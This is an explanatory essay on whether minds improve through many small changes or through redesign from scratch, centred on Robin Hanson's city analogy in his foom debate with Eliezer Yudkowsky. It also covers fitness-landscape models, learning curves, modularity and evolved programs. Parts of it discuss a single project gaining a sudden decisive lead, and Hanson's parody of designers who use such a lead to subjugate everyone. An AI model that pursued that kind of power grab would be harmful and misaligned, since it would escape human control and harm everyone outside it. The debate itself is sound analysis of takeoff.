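# Gradual improvement versus redesign from scratch in the development of minds

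## The claim that minds must improve part by part

People can improve a complex system by changing one or a few parts at a time and keeping the changes that help, or by replacing the whole design. In the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), the difference matters because it affects how very capable machines would arrive. If a better general design for a mind could bring an enormous gain at once, a single research group might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. If minds improve only through many small changes made across many groups, such a leap is unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, holds the second view and has defended it by comparing minds with cities.

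Hanson drew the comparison in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The title plays on "singularity", a hypothetical burst of runaway AI progress. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with the date 9 February 2010. The book collects a long dispute between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether to expect a *local explosion*, or "foom", in which one project's AI goes within weeks from weak to stronger than the rest of the world.

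### New York and the theory of cities

Hanson first estimated the value of land in and around New York City by multiplying the average price of vacant land there by an area of about 2,750 square miles. This gave $5.5 trillion for 2002 and $28 trillion for 2006. The Economist had valued all real estate in developed countries at $62 trillion in 2002. Assuming that land accounts for a third of the value of real estate, Hanson concluded that the New York area held over 30 percent of the value of land in developed countries, though his own figures give about 27 percent.

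These totals are almost certainly much too high. The prices come from Haughwout, Orr and Bedoll's *The Price of Land in the New York Metropolitan Area* (2008), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found average sale prices of $71.95 per square foot in 2002 and $366.08 in the first half of 2006, but advised caution because the mix of parcels on sale may change from year to year. The sales also clustered in the most densely built districts, so multiplying their average price by the whole area inflates the result. Albouy, Ehrlich and Shin, in *Metropolitan Land Values* (2018), corrected for where the sales took place and valued the metropolitan area's urban land, on a narrower definition of 749 square miles, at about $2.5 trillion on average between 2005 and 2010. They valued all urban land in the United States at $30.4 trillion in 2006. If Hanson's $28 trillion for New York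 were right, all other American cities combined would account for less than a tenth of that total.

The analogy still holds after the correction, because it depends only on New York's value lying mainly in how people and activities are arranged there. The better data support Hanson on this point. Albouy and colleagues estimate that land near the centre of New York was worth about 22 times as much as land ten miles out. That gap reflects who and what is close by and, as one commenter on the post added, how tightly zoning rules restrict building, rather than differences in the soil. Hanson notes that the Earth has some 72,000 other squares of the same size, and that anyone who could make people expect equally useful neighbours in one of them could sell the land for trillions.

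Yet nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. It took shape mostly in the age of horses, early cars and typewriters, and no one deeply understands why it works so well. Different people know different parts, mostly from rough experience.

Hanson then imagines that some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a city around the latest technology. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the payoff from every other improvement, so the gains compound. People pay trillions to move in. The designers spend the money on better theory and still better cities, then on weapons, and finally they subjugate everyone else. Hanson asks whether the friends of freedom should hurry to find the theory first. The story parodies each step of the local explosion, with a city in place of the AI.

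Hanson answers that nobody worries about it because nobody believes that such a theory is waiting to be found. Cities work well when a great many details are right. New technology allows better cities, but it arrives gradually, so no city suddenly becomes far better than the rest. He thinks the same of minds, which he describes in the post on Overcoming Bias as vast structures of parts that depend on one another much as the citizens of a city do. He rejects the "blank-slate" design of a mind, or *redesign from scratch*, which means replacing the whole plan of a system at once instead of changing its parts one or a few at a time.

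### The argument in steps

Hanson gives the argument in a few sentences. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs as follows.

1. A mind has many parts.
2. The value of a change to one part depends on what the other parts are like. (The degree to which this holds is the system's *interdependence*.)
3. No theory predicts the joint effect of changing many parts at once.
4. A total redesign, which changes nearly everything at once, will therefore consist mostly of mistakes.
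5. Large gains therefore come from the accumulation of small ones.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which concerns what designers know, because premises 1 and 2 alone do not favour small steps. In the parody, interdependence drives the spiral because each improvement raises the value of the next. A designer who understood the connections between parts could make ten changes that help only in combination, which someone working on one part at a time might never find. Without that understanding, a designer could break something through any of those connections.

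Hanson says cost is secondary. He grants that changes may be cheaper in a city built on empty ground, where there is nothing to tear down, but he writes that for this to help, "you have to be damn sure you know which changes are actually good ideas".

The success of a redesign from scratch depends heavily on how much the designer knows. Suppose a new design contains 100 choices that must all fit together, and the designer gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the designer's reliability rises to 99.9 percent per choice, the chance of complete success rises to about 90 percent, even though the number of parts and their dependence on one another are unchanged. Real systems tolerate more error than this, since a few bad choices usually lower performance without ruining it, but the direction of the effect is the same.

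Readers of the post on Overcoming Bias objected that minds differ from cities in important ways. One argued that AI designers can take much bolder steps than city planners, because a new city means moving millions of tons of material while a new AI means rearranging very little. The commenter added that a city produces value only once people have moved there, which is slow and expensive even if the new city is plainly better. Someone replied that an AI design, too, is useless until someone has built the hardware and many people have brought it their problems.

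The objection about material concerns cost, which Hanson had already treated as secondary, but cost also affects how much designers need to know beforehand. If a complete design is cheap to build and test, they can build many, measure them and keep the best without knowing in advance which changes are good. Premise 3 would still be true, but premise 4 would matter less, because designers would discard most of the mistakes. How far this helps depends on how many designs a group can afford to try and how rare the good ones are. Another commenter attacked the analogy more directly, saying it was far more obvious that city planning consists of getting details right than that AI does.

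### Size, starting point and speed

Conclusion 5 also claims more than the premises support. The premises are evidence against changing everything at once, but they do not rule out a very large gain from changing one part and leaving the rest alone. One commenter on the post separated the question of whether one team might suddenly gain a lead from the question of whether a clean-slate design has an advantage over step-by-step modification. How the total grows is a third question, and answering one of the three does not necessarily answer the others.

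The *lumpiness* of progress is the degree to which it comes from a few large improvements rather than many small ones. Hanson expects low lumpiness in AI because he finds it in innovation generally, though in a later post on Overcoming Bias he names nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as possible exceptions. How lumpy progress is depends partly on how it is measured. A commenter there observed that the first atomic bomb required many small advances, none of which increased the achievable explosive yield until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

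A large improvement is not by itself evidence that redesigning from scratch works better than modifying what exists, because a team might start over and gain only a little, or replace a single component and gain a great deal.

Gradual improvement can be fast, because "gradual" describes the size of the steps rather than their rate. An improvement of 1 percent every day multiplies performance about 38 times in a year without one large step. A tenfold improvement once every fifty years averages under 5 percent a year, even though each step is huge. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), argue that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold and, by putting those AIs to work on AI research, could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

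Hanson expects change to be gradual but fast. He thinks it will be rapid once AI can replace most human workers, but expects it to spread across the world instead of concentrating in one system. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that most critics of the local explosion objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson also expects a long wait before human-level AI, which he put at least a century away in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). That prediction about speed could be badly wrong even if he is right about the size of the steps.

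### Minds as neural networks

Most of today's leading AI systems are *neural networks*, programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function and passes on the result. The weights are the network's *parameters*, and a large language model has many billions of them.

*Training* sets the network's parameters automatically. A computer feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text, and compares its output with the right answer, in this case the next word. The computer then calculates which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Training compute grows roughly with the number of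 parameters multiplied by the amount of data.

The *architecture* of a mind or model is the general plan of its parts and how they connect, apart from what it has learned. Its *content* is the knowledge and specific skills it holds. In a neural network, engineers choose the architecture, and training puts the content into the parameters. Most current language models are based on the Transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each piece of a text, it draws information from other pieces, in proportions that depend on learned weights.

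Before he wrote about cities, Hanson defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, in a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson reasoned that if Lenat was right, a better architecture was less likely to cause a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that a mind's architecture limits what anyone can teach it, and that no amount of instruction will teach a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Neural networks partly support both views. Content matters as much as Lenat thought, but it comes from training, and some architectures absorb it far better than others.

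Training also changes what a designer must do under premise 3. A city planner has to get the details right, while the designer of a network leaves billions of interdependent details to an automatic process that adjusts them together. The network's designer has to know only whether the general plan will train well, which a small trial run may reveal. Hanson's argument still applies fully to the plan itself, because its parts, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step, are interdependent. A new architecture also usually cannot use the old parameters, so designers who start over must pay again for the compute that produced the content.

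### What would count against the claim

Hanson told AI Impacts that the most obvious evidence that would shift his view would be actual large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He also proposed building systems with different architectures, varying the effort that goes into filling them with content, and measuring how much each factor contributes. He said everyone agrees that architecture makes some difference, but they disagree about whether it is 1 percent, 10 percent, a factor of two or a factor of 100. A gain of 10 percent is worth having but hardly changes when powerful AI arrives. If the difference is a factor of 10 or 100, one group could find a better architecture and suddenly be that far ahead.

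Another test of the claim is to compare human and chimpanzee brains. Hanson understood the research to show that they share much the same architecture, with modest improvements in the abilities that let people learn from one another. A major architectural difference would be evidence against his view.

Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed earlier Go programs without using any human knowledge of the game's strategy. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that a single result like this is weak evidence that progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. He argued that one big earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He suggested looking at citations instead. After adjusting for each field's average, the spread between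 little-cited and much-cited papers is much the same across most fields, so an unusually unequal spread in machine learning would suggest unusually lumpy progress there. In an addition to the post, Hanson acknowledged that the test would fail if citations follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, because the spread would then look the same however lumpy the progress was. He thought this unlikely.

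These tests mostly concern the size of improvements. Showing that starting over beats modifying would require a system redesigned from scratch that outperformed the old one after equal further work on both. Premise 2 would weaken if improvements to different parts gave the same benefit whether engineers made them one at a time or together. Premise 3 would fail if someone could use a theory to identify good designs before anyone built them.

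## Mathematical models of improving a system whose parts interact

Hanson argued that interdependence makes most total redesigns fail. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have put the same idea into equations. Their models show how fast the odds of success fall as more parts interact, and when small steps work poorly.

### Fitness landscapes and the NK model

A *fitness landscape* assigns a performance score to every possible design and places similar designs next to each other. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932 to describe evolution, where "fitness" means success in reproducing, but the score can measure any kind of performance. In the simplest version, a design is a string of zeros and ones, each digit gives the state of one part, and two designs are neighbours if they differ in one digit. A system with ten parts has 1,024 possible designs, each with ten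 neighbours.

Gradual improvement is then an uphill walk. The designer keeps moving to a higher-scoring neighbour until there is none. This stopping point is a *local peak*, and it may score far below the best design on the map.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues devised the *NK model* in the 1980s to study how interdependence shapes these landscapes. N is the number of parts, and K is the number of other parts that affect what each part contributes. Each part has a table listing its contribution for every combination of its own state and the states of its K partners (Kaznatcheev 2013, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*). If parts have two possible states, each table has 2^(K+1) entries. A design's score is the sum of the contributions, and researchers usually fill the tables with random numbers.

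A case with three parts and K = 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose part 1 depends on part 2, part 2 on part 3, and part 3 on part 1. All three parts use the same table of contributions, which keeps the sums short. A part contributes 6 points if it and the part it depends on are both in state 0, and 9 points if both are in state 1. It contributes 3 points if only it is in state 1, and 2 points if only the part it depends on is in state 1.

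| Design | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 6 + 6 + 6 | 18 |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 3 + 6 + 2 | 11 |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 9 + 3 + 2 | 14 |
| 111 | 9 + 9 + 9 | 27 |

The design 000 is a local peak, because any single change lowers its score from 18 to 11. A builder who tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay there, even though 111 scores 50% higher. Someone who changes all three parts together reaches 111 in one move. A builder could find that combination by trying all eight designs, but a system with 100 parts has about 10^30 designs, far too many to try.

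K controls how often such traps occur. If K is 0, each part has one best state regardless of the others' states, so the landscape has a single peak and any uphill walk reaches it in at most N steps. If K is N − 1, every part affects every other, so changing one digit replaces all the contributions, and neighbouring designs have unrelated scores.

Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, analysed a landscape of unrelated scores. A design with N parts is a local peak if it beats all N of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 parts, that gives about 50,000 local peaks among roughly a million designs. An uphill walk from the worst design stops after about log2 N steps, which is about four steps for 20 parts and seven for 100. Strong interdependence therefore also hurts gradual improvement badly, because the builder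 gets stuck after only a few steps.

### Changing many parts at once

Most real landscapes lie between these extremes, and similar designs tend to have similar scores. Kauffman and Levin considered a designer on such a landscape who changes many parts at once. If enough parts change, the new design's score no longer depends on the old one's, so the result is effectively a random draw from all possible designs. They compared this to the Alps, where moving one metre barely changes a person's altitude but moving 50 kilometres could leave them at any altitude.

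Suppose the current design is better than half of all designs, and the designer tries one long jump per generation (one round of trials). Each jump has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a better design, so the average wait is two generations. The better design is equally likely to lie anywhere in the upper half, so on average it leaves a quarter of all designs above it. The next wait then averages four generations, and the two after that average eight and sixteen. The wait doubles each time because each success halves, on average, the share of designs that would be a further improvement.

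From this, Kauffman and Levin derived the approximate number of improvements S after G generations:

S = log2 G + 1

The formula applies when a large population tries many jumps in each generation and keeps the best. By this formula, the population finds about 11 improvements in the first 1,000 generations and only about ten more in the next 999,000. For a designer who tries a single jump each time, the formula becomes S = log2 G.

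In the formula, every success lands exactly halfway to the top, and Kauffman and Levin noted that this slightly overstates the number of improvements. The mathematical theory of records, which they mention as related, gives a more exact figure. If all generations are the same size, each of the first G is equally likely to contain the best design so far, so the chance that the latest one contains it is 1/G. The sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., gives an average of about 7.5 improvements after 1,000 generations and 14.4 after 1,000,000. Improvement slows in the same way as in the formula, but somewhat more severely.

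Kauffman and Levin tested the law on two problems. The first was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. They used 100 cities. When they rearranged the whole tour at random each time, the number of improvements rose by about 0.8 each time the number of generations doubled. Their formula predicts 1, and the theory of records predicts 0.69. The second problem was to rewire simplified models of gene networks until they produced a chosen pattern of activity. Rewiring half the connections at a time gave results close to the formula.

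Kauffman and Levin also varied the size of the change to the salesman's tour. Swapping two cities at a time improved the tour quickly but stalled after about 60 steps. Making two or three swaps at once kept improving it for much longer. Four swaps did worse than three, and complete rearrangement did worst of all. They explained that a process making very large changes finds a good hill but then makes no use of it. On this problem, the best policy was to change a few things together rather than make the smallest possible changes or redesign from scratch.

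The odds also depend on how good the current design is. Half of all designs beat an average one, and distant designs include much better ones than near neighbours do, so Kauffman and Levin expect long jumps to dominate early on and local refinement to take over later. In their example, people could easily think of very different and better bicycles soon after the first crude ones appeared, but later builders struggled to make even minor improvements. If the current plan for artificial minds resembles the first bicycles, a total replacement has a fair chance of success, but if it already ranks in the best millionth of possible plans, a random replacement has almost none. Nobody knows where it ranks, which leaves a gap in any argument from this model to AI.

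The law also doesn't predict how large each improvement will be. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 random designs averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9, so trying a thousand times as many designs yields only a modest gain. But if a few designs are enormously better than the rest, random jumps would produce long periods without progress followed by a huge advance. The law supports Hanson's premise that blind redesigns mostly fail, but it does not establish that large gains must come from accumulating small ones.

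Both outcomes assume that designers jump at random. A theory that let them draw only from the best thousandth of designs would immediately put them about ten successes ahead, because halving ten times leaves about a thousandth. After that, the wait would again double with each success unless the theory also improved.

### Whether size itself is an obstacle

More discouragingly, Kauffman and Levin found that the larger the system, the closer the best design they reached was to the average. They scored each gene network by how closely it matched the target, and unselected networks averaged 0.5. After 100 generations of long jumps, the mean score was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.77 for networks of 50 genes, and 0.67 for networks of 100 genes.

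Researchers came to call this the *complexity catastrophe*. It arises because many random contributions tend to average out when added together. As parts are added, outstanding totals become rare faster than the number of neighbouring designs grows, so the search runs out of improvements at a mediocre level. If this held for minds, neither step-by-step improvement nor random redesign would lift a large and densely connected mind far above the average of all possible ones. Much better designs could still exist, and a designer who knows more might find them by another method.

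Kauffman and Levin themselves wrote that the result was "not universal". In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (1999), Solow, Burnetas and colleagues traced it to the model's mathematical assumptions. They showed through analysis and simulation that relaxing any one of these assumptions weakens the catastrophe, so evolution may be able to produce very fit organisms even when their genes interact heavily.

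In the NK model, changing a part replaces every contribution that depends on it with a new random number unrelated to the old one. New tyres change how a car brakes, but its new braking distance is still related to the old one. The NK model therefore exaggerates the damage that interdependence does in systems where a small change to one part has a small effect on the others.

### How connections slow improvement

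Manufacturers have long noticed that unit costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage, typically 20 percent, each time total production to date doubles. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives this pattern from a model of trial and error in a design whose parts interact.

The design has n components, and its total cost is the sum of their individual costs. A change to any component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at innovation has four steps.

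1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that its change would affect.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old ones.

Success becomes rarer as d grows. Suppose that each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that earlier progress has brought the average cost down to 0.1. With d = 1, a new cost has a 1 in 10 chance of being lower than the old one. With d = 2, two new costs must add up to less than 0.2. All possible pairs of costs form a unit square, and the successful pairs fill a triangle in one corner with an area of 0.02, so the chance is 1 in 50. With d = 3, the successful combinations fill a pyramid in the corner of a cube, and the chance is about 1 in 222. In general, the chance is C^d/d!, where C is the affected group's current total cost. For ten linked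 components, C is 1 and the chance is about 1 in 3.6 million.

The rate of progress follows from this. A successful trial lowers the cost by an amount roughly proportional to the cost c itself, and the chance of success is proportional to c^d. Multiplying the two shows that the cost falls at a rate proportional to c^(d+1), so it falls more and more slowly. McNerney and colleagues also allow components to differ in how hard they are to improve. They describe this with a number γ (gamma), such that the chance of drawing a cost below some small value x is proportional to x^γ. A higher γ makes cheap versions of a component rarer. After many attempts t, the cost follows

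c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Cutting the cost another tenfold therefore takes 10^(γd) times as many attempts as designers have already made. The numbers below are for γ = 1.

| Linked components (d) | Chance of success when costs average 0.1 | Attempts needed for a further tenfold cut | Fall in cost each time attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1,000 times as many | 21% |
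| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 10 billion times as many | 7% |

The typical 20 percent fall in manufacturing corresponds to a γd of about 3.

The total number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent and affects only how long the steady decline takes to begin. In this model, Hanson's first premise, that a mind has many parts, therefore does not by itself imply slower long-run improvement. A design with a million components improves at the same long-run rate as one with a hundred if each component affects the same small number of others.

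The formula also allows a direct comparison of redesign with modification, because redrawing the entire design in each trial is the case in which d equals n. Take ten components that have no effect on one another. Someone who improves them one at a time needs 10 times as many attempts for each tenfold cut in cost. Someone who redraws all ten together and looks only at the total needs 10 billion times as many. Interdependence cannot explain the difference, since the components are independent. The redesigner needs more attempts because they judge ten changes by a single total, so a good change gets thrown out along with nine bad ones.

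#### Uneven designs and large steps

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve when someone changes it directly or changes another component that affects it. Each such change alters a group of components together, and a component improves most easily through the smallest group that includes it. The component whose smallest group is largest is the bottleneck. In the long run, it determines how fast the whole technology improves, and the size of that group replaces d in the formula.

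McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each of three designs with seven components. In one design, four components were equally the hardest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, the hardest component could improve only as part of a group of at least four, while the next hardest needed a group of two. As the other components became cheaper, the hardest one came to account for most of the cost. The total then barely changed for long periods and dropped sharply whenever a trial succeeded.

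In this model, the lumpiness of progress, which Hanson expects to be low in AI, depends on how the components are connected. A design with many equal bottlenecks improves steadily, while one with a single severe bottleneck improves in rare, large steps. Even those large steps come from changing one group of components and leaving the rest alone, so they don't support starting over.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their trials ignore everything engineers know, and that an intelligent designer should do better. They also hold the pattern of connections fixed, although improvements often come from changing it, so their model leaves out a possible benefit of redesign. Suppose a new plan is no cheaper at first but reduces d from 3 to 2. Each further tenfold cut in cost then takes 100 times as many attempts instead of 1,000, so the new plan eventually becomes much cheaper, even though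 a comparison of costs at the time of the switch would show no advantage.

Their paper proposes tests against the history of real technologies but reports none. It also notes that γ is hard to measure separately from d, so an observed rate of progress does not show how connected a design is. Only experiments can determine how strongly the components of a language model interact.

### Watchmakers, safes and nearly separate parts

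If connections between parts make a system hard to improve, designers can try to have fewer of them. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the classic case for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), long before the models of Kauffman and McNerney. He describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current group.

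Simon assumed a 0.01 probability that the phone rings while either man is adding a part, and he calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. The calculation is wrong because one of the three ratios he multiplied compared the work each man loses per interruption, when he needed the work lost per finished assembly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and gives a correct method based on an analysis by Tom Leighton.

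Each part takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and every failure forces the watchmaker to restart the assembly, so the expected number of steps for an assembly of k parts is 100 × (0.99^(−k) − 1). Tempus, with k = 1,000, needs 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 1,174 steps to complete 111 assemblies of ten parts. He is faster by a factor of 1,973, about half of what Simon reported.

Stable groups help a builder much more when mistakes are frequent than when they are rare. If the phone rings with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the same calculation gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, a ratio of only 1.5.

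Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. The clicks give the burglar separate feedback on each dial, whereas the designer who redraws ten components sees only the total. Training a neural network also provides feedback on each parameter, but this feedback is reliable only for small changes.

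Simon generalised these examples into the idea of a *nearly decomposable* system, whose parts form groups that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Engineers now call this *modularity*. He illustrated it with a well-insulated building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to match one another. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rest of the building affects it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

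A designer can therefore work on one group while treating the others as fixed, or replace an entire group as long as its interactions with the rest stay the same. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, modularity keeps d small however large n becomes, and they suggest reducing connections to speed up long-run progress. Modularity also makes a new overall design less risky, since a team can assemble it from groups that already work, which is much less drastic than the blank-slate design Hanson criticises.

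Whether minds have this structure is an empirical question. Simon granted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature because systems built from stable groups are the ones that have had time to evolve. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, found it a little optimistic to assume that links between groups matter less than links within them. He wrote that these cross-group links are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Saltzer warns that the right way to divide a system may be very hard to find among thousands of divisions that look equally plausible but are wrong. Redesigning a system to make it modular requires knowing where its boundaries belong, which takes some of the understanding that Hanson thinks designers lack.

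### Landscapes that defeat small steps

Gradual improvement can get stuck on a low peak. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev studied a less familiar problem, that an uphill walk may take impossibly long to reach any peak.

His main result is that when each part has two or more partners (K = 2 or more), finding even a local peak on every such NK landscape is as hard as any problem in a large class called *polynomial local search*. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for the hardest problems in this class, meaning that the time any method needs would grow faster than every fixed power of the number of parts. When K is 0 or 1, a computer can quickly find the best design of all.

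This limit applies to every procedure, including evolution with sexual reproduction and an engineer who redesigns everything at once, so it gives redesign no advantage. Kaznatcheev also proved a limit specific to small steps, without relying on unproven assumptions. For some NK landscapes and some starting designs, the length of every path that goes uphill one change at a time grows exponentially with the number of parts, so no rule for choosing among the available improvements can help.

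Gradual improvement can be very slow even on a landscape with a single peak. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about algorithms to show that, on some landscapes, every design has an uphill path to the peak with fewer steps than there are parts, but taking uphill steps at random will almost certainly require a time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of parts. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, a notice about his later work, compares such landscapes to a maze rather than a mountain.

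These worst-case results show that hard landscapes exist, but not how often real systems resemble them. Biologists had usually simulated landscapes with random tables, which amounts to studying the average case. Kaznatcheev studied the worst case because he saw no good evidence for any particular way of filling the tables. A walk that never reaches a peak can always improve further, though it may stay far from the best design. Kaznatcheev therefore expects organisms to have room for further adaptation indefinitely.

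More recent work shows that this can happen even when the parts are sparsely connected. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built a chain of eight-part blocks, each linked only to its neighbours. Pathwidth measures how closely a network resembles a thin chain, and a pathwidth of three means that someone could check every interaction by moving along the system with at most four parts in view at a time. From one starting design, every uphill path through the system is exponentially long. If the interactions form a tree, with no loops, an uphill path in a system of N parts takes at most N(N + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 parts. Kaznatcheev and Volgering suspect that a pathwidth of two is also too simple to make every path long, but they have not proved it.

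A method that does not proceed by small improvements can solve the same sparse systems easily. Someone who knows all the interactions can move along the chain and record the best score attainable so far for each of the 16 or fewer settings of the parts in view. At the end of the chain, they can read the best design from these records. The work grows in proportion to the length of the chain, while the work of the uphill walk grows exponentially. In this case, computing a new design from scratch is much faster than modifying the old one step by step. But the computation requires a complete list of which parts interact and how strongly, and Hanson's third premise is that the designers of minds have no such list.

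## Evidence from evolved organisms and brains

Natural selection produced eyes, immune systems and human brains without any record of which parts interact. Most mutations do nothing or cause harm, and the few that help their carriers reproduce become more common. Evolved organisms therefore show that changes to individual parts can produce complex systems without any understanding of the whole.

### Why every step has to pay

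A *complex adaptation* is a feature, such as an eye, that needs many genes and whose parts work only in combination. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) uses a simplified example to explain why such a feature can't be present in some members of a species and absent in others. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs independently in 20 percent of the population. The chance that a person has all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125.

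Selection can do little to make the lens gene more common, because the gene helps only the 1 in 625 carriers who also have the other four genes. If good sight gave people 5 percent more surviving children, the lens gene would give its carriers 0.008 percent more on average. In a population of a few thousand, chance would outweigh an advantage that small.

Sexual reproduction adds another difficulty, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. If one parent carries a single copy of each of the five genes and the other carries none, about 1 child in 32 inherits all five. With 50 genes, the odds are about 1 in a million billion.

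Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, conclude that all members of a species must share its complex adaptations. Human stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but virtually everyone has one with the same basic design. They expect human minds to share a design too, with inherited personality differences being mostly differences of degree.

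They allow some exceptions. A trait that depends on a single gene, such as the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, survives the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. One gene can also act as a switch between two complex designs if everybody carries the genes for both, as with male and female development in mammals.

If the genes for an eye cannot spread as a set, they must have spread one after another. Yudkowsky describes the sequence in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Gene A must be useful by itself to spread. Once most of the species carries A, a gene B that works only alongside A benefits most of its carriers, so B spreads too. Later versions of A may rely on B, and then neither gene works without the other.

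Yudkowsky writes that gene A must be nearly universal before selection favours gene B much. A reader of the post objected that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population carries A, provided B does no harm without A, because selection for B is then still a fifth as strong. This is right for two genes, but the penalty multiplies with each further prerequisite, and four prerequisites at 20 percent each weaken selection by the factor of 625 given above.

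Tooby and Cosmides note that an engineer who makes a major change to one part of a car usually alters other parts to match. Random mutation almost never produces such a matched set of changes, so they think evolution proceeds mainly through limited changes to one or a few parts that leave the rest working. For evolved organisms, their theory is consistent with Hanson's conclusion that large gains accumulate from small ones.

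### Evolving computer programs

Biologists can rarely reconstruct every step that led to a complex organ, because most of the intermediate forms are extinct. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues avoided this problem by letting computer programs evolve and recording every ancestor.

Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. Copying introduced random errors. The programs competed for processing time, and any program that could perform one of nine logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits ran faster and so made more copies. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logical instruction, and performing EQU requires using it at least five times, along with other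 instructions that fetch, store and output the numbers. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

The researchers varied which operations earned a reward.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tried more programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the original length. But no particular simpler operation was essential, since each of the eight was missing from at least one of the 23 programs that immediately preceded EQU.

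In one population, Lenski and colleagues took the first program that could perform the operation EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with a blank. For 35 of them, the replacement left the program unable to perform EQU. Yet the program's parent, which couldn't perform EQU, differed from it by only one mutation. Most of the 35 instructions were already in place because they served simpler operations. A system that fails when any one of 35 parts is missing can therefore evolve step by step.

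Some of the mutations that led to the operation EQU reduced fitness. In one population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler operation and more than halved the program's fitness, but when the researchers reversed it in the successful program, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. Populations can thus get through a brief drop in fitness that would stop a process that accepts only improvements.

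The last mutation earned the program the 32-fold reward for EQU but lost it a fourfold reward for another operation, so its total reward rose about eightfold in one step. Performance improved unevenly, although every change to the design was small. The size of this jump doesn't show how large such jumps are in nature, because the researchers chose the rewards. They anticipated the objection that rewarding useful intermediates had biased the experiment, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. The experiment can't show how many of them lie on the way to intelligence.

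### Parts that become hard to change

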